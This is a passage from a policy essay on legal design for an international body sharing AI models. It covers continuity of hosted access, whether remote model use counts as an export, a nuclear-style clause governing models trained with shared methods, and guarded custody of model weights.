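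Hosted access needs its own continuity rule because the host can withdraw a model overnight. The contract could require the host to keep an older model available whenever it withdraws a newer one. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so members with such a contract could have kept working with lower-quality models. The body could also buy access from two companies, although a government order might apply to both.

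The statute would also have to settle whether remote use of a model is an export. BIS generally did not treat it as one in its older opinions, but did in the June letter. Congress could let approved users access the body's hosted models without a licence, but require specific permission for each model whose weights someone wants to move. This would resemble the rule that a supply agreement excludes sensitive nuclear technology unless the parties expressly include it. Drafters would also need to define the controlled item. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had controlled weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the June letter treated the whole model as the controlled item. BIS rescinded the 2025 rule in November.

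One clause in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act might be a useful model for sharing AI methods and code, but it would be harder to enforce for AI. If the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, any plant the recipient builds with it must meet all the conditions that apply to American supplies. The AI equivalent would cover any model that a recipient trained with American methods. The nuclear rule can plausibly be enforced because an enrichment or reprocessing plant is large and takes years to build. A government could train a model using a borrowed method, delete the records and claim the model as its own work.

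If members insisted on having the weights outside American control, the body could hold them in a guarded facility and run them for its members. The president would have to make the finding before the first transfer, on the assumption that the weights would eventually leak. The president might be able to make that finding for an older model, which a company might be willing to part with, but probably not for a frontier model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.
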